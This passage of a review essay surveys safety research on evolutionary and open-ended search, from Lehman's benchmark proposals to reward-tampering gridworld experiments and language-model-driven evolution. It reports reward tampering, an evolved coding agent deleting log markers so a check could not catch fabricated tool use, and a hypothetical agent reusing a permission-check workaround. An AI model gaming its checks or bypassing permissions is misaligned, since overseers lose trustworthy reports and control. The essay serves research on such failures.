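### Hazards in the benchmarks

Lehman thinks adding hazards to the standard tasks may help draw researchers to these problems. He proposes putting deep holes or fragile objects into the mazes that evolved robots already navigate, and reserving some environments for testing. For distributional shift, he suggests generating environments automatically, changing their mix as evolution proceeds, and counting the catastrophic failures. A simulated hole does no damage, so a test of safe exploration would have to count the falls of every candidate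 in the run, not just those of the final robot.

Lehman also recommends the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. In the safe exploration gridworld, a robot that is not waterproof crosses an island and must stay out of the water even while learning. At every step, it receives its distance from the nearest water, so success would show that an algorithm can use a warning signal, but not that it can discover what is dangerous. For problems such as side effects, each gridworld has a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues wrote this score separately for each environment, and it doesn't necessarily carry over to other cases of the same problem. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that agents may learn the particular catastrophes in a benchmark rather than how to avoid danger in general.

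### Evolution as a tester

The ability to find loopholes is useful when the aim is to expose them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images using an image-classifying network's confidence that an image belonged to a given class as the measure of fitness. MAP-Elites kept the best image for each class, so a single run could evolve images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures, but the results looked like static or abstract patterns.

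They represented the images in two ways. One mutated each pixel separately, and the other evolved a small network that calculates a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns. Within 200 generations, both methods produced unrecognizable images that a network for reading handwritten digits classified with a median confidence of 99.99 per cent. On the ImageNet network, the median confidence for images mutated pixel by pixel was only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99 per cent. The median for the regular patterns was 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

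Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks to put such images in a separate class. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help the digit network. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, but the new network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the image generator, so a different kind of fooling image might still work.

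Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the network's confidence, also produced fooling images, so evolution was not essential. Evolution's advantages are that it needs only the network's outputs and can collect many different failures in one run. Lehman proposes using evolution in the same way to find situations in which robots fail, and mentions earlier work that applied novelty search to a robot's navigation system and a car's door locks. Such a search can prove that a flaw exists, but it can't show how often the flaw will matter in use, and finding nothing does not prove a system safe.

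### Lessons from biology

Lehman finds other solutions in biology besides cooperation among animals. Empathy and language help people understand what a request leaves unsaid, fear limits curiosity, and genomes tolerate many random mutations.

Cooperation remains an analogy, since Lehman gives no procedure for evolving a robot that understands why a vase matters. He does cite a reinforcement learning method inspired by fear, which stores catastrophic experiences and rehearses them so that the agent learns to avoid similar situations. The agent still has to experience the catastrophes first. Natural selection has the same drawback, because it produced fear through the deaths of animals that had too little of it. Copying that process on real robots would mean accepting the accidents that safe exploration is supposed to prevent.

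Robustness to mutation is the closest to a usable method. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) draw on the Hox genes, which have kept animal body plans stable for 500 million years. They identify the features inside a language model that control its safety behaviour, which make up less than 2 per cent of the total, and let these change only slightly while the rest evolve freely. The idea of protecting a small core came from biology, but they needed other tools to identify the features in it.

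### Does evolution have safety problems of its own?

Lehman leaves open whether evolution creates dangers that existing safety agendas don't cover. He says it might, because evolutionary algorithms don't formally follow a gradient and some have no explicit objective.

So far, the lack of a gradient looks like the weaker reason. Gradient ascent and evolution produced different-looking fooling images, but both exploited the same weakness in the classifier. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) does find a difference between gradient methods and evolution strategies, a family of algorithms that some researchers had seen as a rough way of estimating gradients. Evolution strategies improve the average score of a group of slightly different networks instead of the score of one. This leads them towards policies that tolerate mutation, which should make exploration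 safer.

Search without an objective is harder to fit into the five problems. Reward hacking requires a score that stands in for a designer's goal, but novelty search has no such score, and the programs in Tierra had no task at all. Nobody could say that the products of such searches had failed, but they might still do harm if someone used them. Some researchers hope that this kind of search will eventually produce human-level intelligence, and Lehman suggests that it may need its own safety agenda. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) set out such an agenda for open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new kinds of solution without a single fixed target.

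## 2020 to 2026: follow-up, experiments and evolution with language models

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Lehman wrote that agenda, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, at Uber AI. They start from the point that designers have little direct influence on open-ended search. A fitness function for a walking robot is at least an attempt to describe walking. In open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives and an environment and hopes that something valuable will come out, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy without choosing its products.

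### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which things can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which normally includes nobody getting hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn.

Their main example is biological evolution, imagined as a process someone set up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its only explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that goal. Humans ended up with agent incentives such as hunger and sexual desire, which served survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment but do so less well today. Obesity and drug addiction now kill more people in rich countries than starvation does, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction.

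A gap between the first two levels is like a badly written fitness function, but harder to close, because the incentive is only a guess about what will eventually produce the desired result. A gap between the second and third levels is like distributional shift.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every gap between an agent's objective and its behavior as a fault. People can question their desires and pursue justice or art instead of having as many children as possible, and the three researchers attribute nearly everything of moral worth to that freedom. They therefore see a basic tension between open-ended search and much of AI safety research, which tries to tie an agent closely to its objective. The human example is limited, since it is a single case and people judge the outcome by their own standards. Other agents might depart from their objectives in ways people would hate. The paper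 leaves open how likely evolution is to produce agents with values like ours.

Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecology without solving the problem they were brought in for.

### Two proposed tests

One proposed experiment measures how predictable a search's outcome is. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy its state, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies produce similar agents, their shared history largely settled the outcome, and a designer may be able to steer the search through its early conditions. If they diverge widely, later chance events matter more. The test is less informative about rare dangers. If one continuation in a hundred produced a harmful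 agent, 20 continuations would miss it about 82 per cent of the time.

Another proposal, selective discovery, turns safe exploration into a benchmark. MAP-Elites receives lists of wanted and forbidden niches and must find high-scoring solutions for the wanted niches without ever finding one for a forbidden niche. In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many new policies as possible without trying one that crashes into a wall.

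A crash during testing already counts as a failure, so the algorithm has to predict which policies will crash from what it knows about related ones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it could avoid niches similar in meaning to a forbidden one. This works only if things with similar meanings also lie close together in the search. They may not, since Stanley bred an image of a car from one of an alien face.

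Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, later put the unpredictability into formal terms. Let *A*ₜ be what the system produces at time *t*, *M*ₜ the predictions of an observer who has seen everything up to *t*, and *L* the error of those predictions. The definition of open-endedness they adopt has two conditions. For any later time *t*′ there must be a still later time *t*\* at which

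E[*L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ\*)] > E[*L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ′)],

so an observer who stops watching at *t* eventually faces something harder to predict. And for any times *t* < *t*′ < *t*\*,

E[*L*(*M*ₜ′, *A*ₜ\*)] < E[*L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ\*)],

so an observer who watches for longer predicts better.

Sheth and colleagues conclude from the first condition that nobody can foresee at the start whether the later products will be safe. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, since a system that composed ever stranger melodies would meet it without endangering anyone. The second condition also leaves some room for oversight, because it means that continued observation is useful. They also argue that a system can't combine safety, speed and novelty. They support this with examples such as drug discovery and games, but no experiments.

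### The Oslo experiments on reward tampering

If a search keeps many kinds of solution, some of them may be safe even when the highest-scoring ones are not. Nilsen tested this idea on reward tampering in a 2021 master's thesis at the University of Oslo, *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had distinguished two forms of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which an agent changes either the reward function itself or the information that the function receives. The robot that tips over bins exploits a flaw in the reward function without doing either.

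Nilsen used two of the AI Safety Gridworlds, the test environments that Lehman had recommended. In Rocks and Diamonds, the reward at each step is

*F* = *D*θ_D + *R*θ_R,

where *D* and *R* are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in a goal area, θ_D starts at 1 and θ_R at −1. The agent should push the single diamond into the goal and leave the three rocks outside. But two tiles act as switches, each of which reverses the sign of one θ. An agent that first steps on the rock switch and then pushes everything into the goal receives 4 points per step instead of 1. The safety score, *S* = *D* − *R*, keeps the original values and gives the same agent −2 per step. Over 100 steps, a tampering agent can earn a fitness of up to 300, while the best honest agent gets 93 on both scores.

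In Tomato Watering, the agent should walk over dry plants to water them, and each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. One tile makes all the plants look watered. An agent that goes straight to that tile and stays there earns about 54 points, whereas reinforcement learning agents designed to maximize the safety score earn about 15.

Nilsen ran four algorithms ten times each, with one million evaluations per run, and gave none of them the safety score. NEAT selects neural networks for fitness and protects variety in their structure. Novelty search ignores fitness. The other two, MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition, are quality diversity algorithms. In novelty search with local competition, a candidate competes with those that behave most like it.

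The last three algorithms need a measure of behaviour, and Nilsen tried two kinds. The task-specific measure recorded where the diamond and rocks ended up, or how many plants the agent watered and how many tiles it visited. The generic measure recorded only the agent's moves or, for MAP-Elites, how often it moved in each direction.

In Rocks and Diamonds with the task-specific measure, NEAT lost its safe solutions as its best fitness rose, and the best safety score in its population fell to 0. Both quality diversity algorithms kept an agent with the optimal score of 93 in all ten runs. Novelty search also found such agents, but some runs later lost them. According to Nilsen, many different networks behave alike, so NEAT's protection of structural variety did not stop its best candidates from converging on the same tampering behaviour.

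The choice of measure probably explains much of the result. An agent that leaves the rocks outside occupies a different part of the behaviour map from one that pushes everything in, so the two rarely compete. The measure doesn't record whether an agent touched a switch, but the final positions it records are close to what the safety score counts.

With the generic measure, both quality diversity algorithms still preserved safe agents in many runs, and Nilsen found no significant difference from the task-specific versions. But ten runs are too few to show that the two measures work equally well, and the best safety scores declined as the runs went on.

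The generic measure failed in Tomato Watering. The best safety scores stayed around 10, and in all ten runs of novelty search with local competition, every agent in the final population tampered. The measure counted each different route to the tampering tile as a new behaviour. With the task-specific measure, some agents watered plants, but no algorithm reliably found good agents. Nilsen relates the difference between the two environments to how hard tampering is. Tampering takes more skill than the honest task in Rocks and Diamonds but far less in Tomato Watering, where every algorithm that used fitness found the best tampering score within 100 evaluations.

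Nilsen, Nygaard and Ellefsen published the study in a journal in 2023 as *Reward tampering and evolutionary computation*. Its abstract reports the same overall pattern as the thesis, without scores, but words one conclusion more cautiously. The thesis concludes that finding safe solutions does not depend on human expertise, while the abstract says that general diversity methods find them given "only a minimal degree" of it.

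Even if the population contains a safe agent, the user still has to identify it. The map in Rocks and Diamonds had room for 10,000 agents, and a user who picked the agent with the highest fitness would get one that tampers. Nilsen could count the successes because the gridworlds supply a safety score, which a real application would lack. The map helps a user who already knows to look for a diamond in the goal and rocks outside it. Anyone else would have to inspect the agents, which is the kind of supervision Lehman hoped to reduce.

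Nilsen also worries about "behaviour tampering". An agent that can change its reward function might also change the record of its behaviour, so that it appears to do something new while doing whatever earns the most reward.

### Language models as the source of mutations

By 2025, researchers were using language models to propose the changes that random mutation used to supply. The model receives a program, often with test results or examples of other high-scoring programs, and writes a modified version for an automatic evaluator to score. Selection still depends on the score, but unlike random mutation, a language model can rewrite a whole function in a single step and use any information in its input about how the scoring works.

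In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that modify their own code. Their system starts with one agent built around a language model, which stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

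In another experiment, the researchers tried to reduce a common fault in language models, whose output sometimes describes tool use that never happened. They scored each agent with a check that relied on markers in its logs. Agent 114 in the archive removed the markers, so the check could no longer detect the fault, though agent 96 did not cheat. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, agent 114 tampered with the input to its reward function, as the gridworld agent did by standing on the tile that made every plant look watered.

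The archive keeps each agent's ancestry, so people can trace such a trick to the modification that introduced it. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents in isolated environments under human oversight, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. These precautions do not make the score itself reliable, and a false score would misdirect later rounds too, because the method assumes that an agent that scores better at coding is also better at improving agents.

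AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with a language model, caused similar problems in safety research. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used it to design probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect attempts at misuse. One run tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best performance the researchers considered possible.

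Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to generate difficult test prompts for these defences. The metric counted a missing response as a success, and in early runs some of the evolved prompts stopped the server from responding. The team then counted missing responses as failures, which mitigated the problem. They write that such surprising failures were common. They usually began with a small run and compared the score AlphaEvolve was optimizing with other measures it was not optimizing. When the other measures lagged behind, they looked for the reason before starting a larger run.

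Some of the apparent progress was luck, because a probe's score depends partly on the random numbers used in training it, and selection favours lucky candidates. If the scores of 2,500 equally good designs differed only by random error, the best would appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than it was. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in their run came from this effect, and the final designs gained less on the test data than their earlier scores suggested. The team reduced the noise by training each design several times.

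Such problems are now ordinary enough to appear in product instructions. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the system may raise one part of a combined score and neglect the rest, or exploit rounding errors and leaked test data. It may also ignore a constraint when the score has the form

objective = score − *w* × penalty.

If breaking the constraint raises the score by more than *w* times the penalty, the search can favor solutions that break it. The guide recommends a much larger *w* and, if that fails, an explicit instruction that such solutions are invalid.

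The guide's other advice would have caught the problems in several of the older anecdotes. Google Cloud advises users to keep the scoring code where the language model can't see it, check that nothing outside the permitted section of the program has changed, and be suspicious of a program that finishes almost instantly. It also recommends fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable but allow a search to adapt to those seeds. The guide's final check, testing the winners on data not used in the search, is therefore more important.

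### Shortcuts that persist and safeguards that fade

An agent that modifies itself may carry a successful cheat into later versions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding agents that both find a workaround for a permission check. One uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high task score, and uses it again in later work. If developers then train a new model on that work, the model may inherit the workaround.

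The proposed remedy would make security checks part of selection, so an update that bypasses permissions doesn't survive, however well it performs. This would help only with violations the checks detect.

Gong and colleagues present this as a research framework and report no experiment showing the whole sequence. They note that studies of sandbox escapes, sabotage and hidden behaviours in language models do not necessarily show risks building up over rounds of self-improvement. Even if several descendants share a fault, they may have acquired it separately. To show that the fault was inherited, researchers would have to trace each update and test the descendants independently.

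Liu and colleagues measured a related problem, the loss of safeguards that don't count toward the score. Before testing their method of protecting safety features, they trained three small language models on reasoning problems without protection, using two methods in which the models learn from material they generate themselves. The models refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests at the start and about 70 to 75 per cent after 500 training steps. Most of the fall came in the first 200 steps.

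Liu and colleagues call this evolution, but the models learned by gradient descent, and no population of candidates competed. Complying with harmful requests brought the models no measurable benefit, so the result is closer to a negative side effect than to reward hacking. An evolutionary search could lose safeguards in the same way. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine adds a new agent to its archive only if the agent can still edit code, but that rule does not protect any other trait.

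### Who took up the 2019 paper

The Oslo study is the clearest case of direct influence. Nilsen cites Lehman's observation that evolutionary computation had neglected the five problems, and ends by repeating Lehman's question of whether the lack of a gradient creates new problems.

Other work is linked to the 2019 paper indirectly, through people or other papers. Lehman co-wrote the 2020 agenda, but its reference list omits the 2019 paper. Sheth and colleagues take the tension between creativity and control from that agenda, and cite the agenda and a 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues as the earlier work on the subject. Clune, who worked on both the 2018 collection and the 2020 agenda, is one of the senior researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. Kramár and colleagues encountered reward hacking while building a misuse detector, and cite as precedent a 2025 study by Georgiev and colleagues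 that used AlphaEvolve on mathematics.
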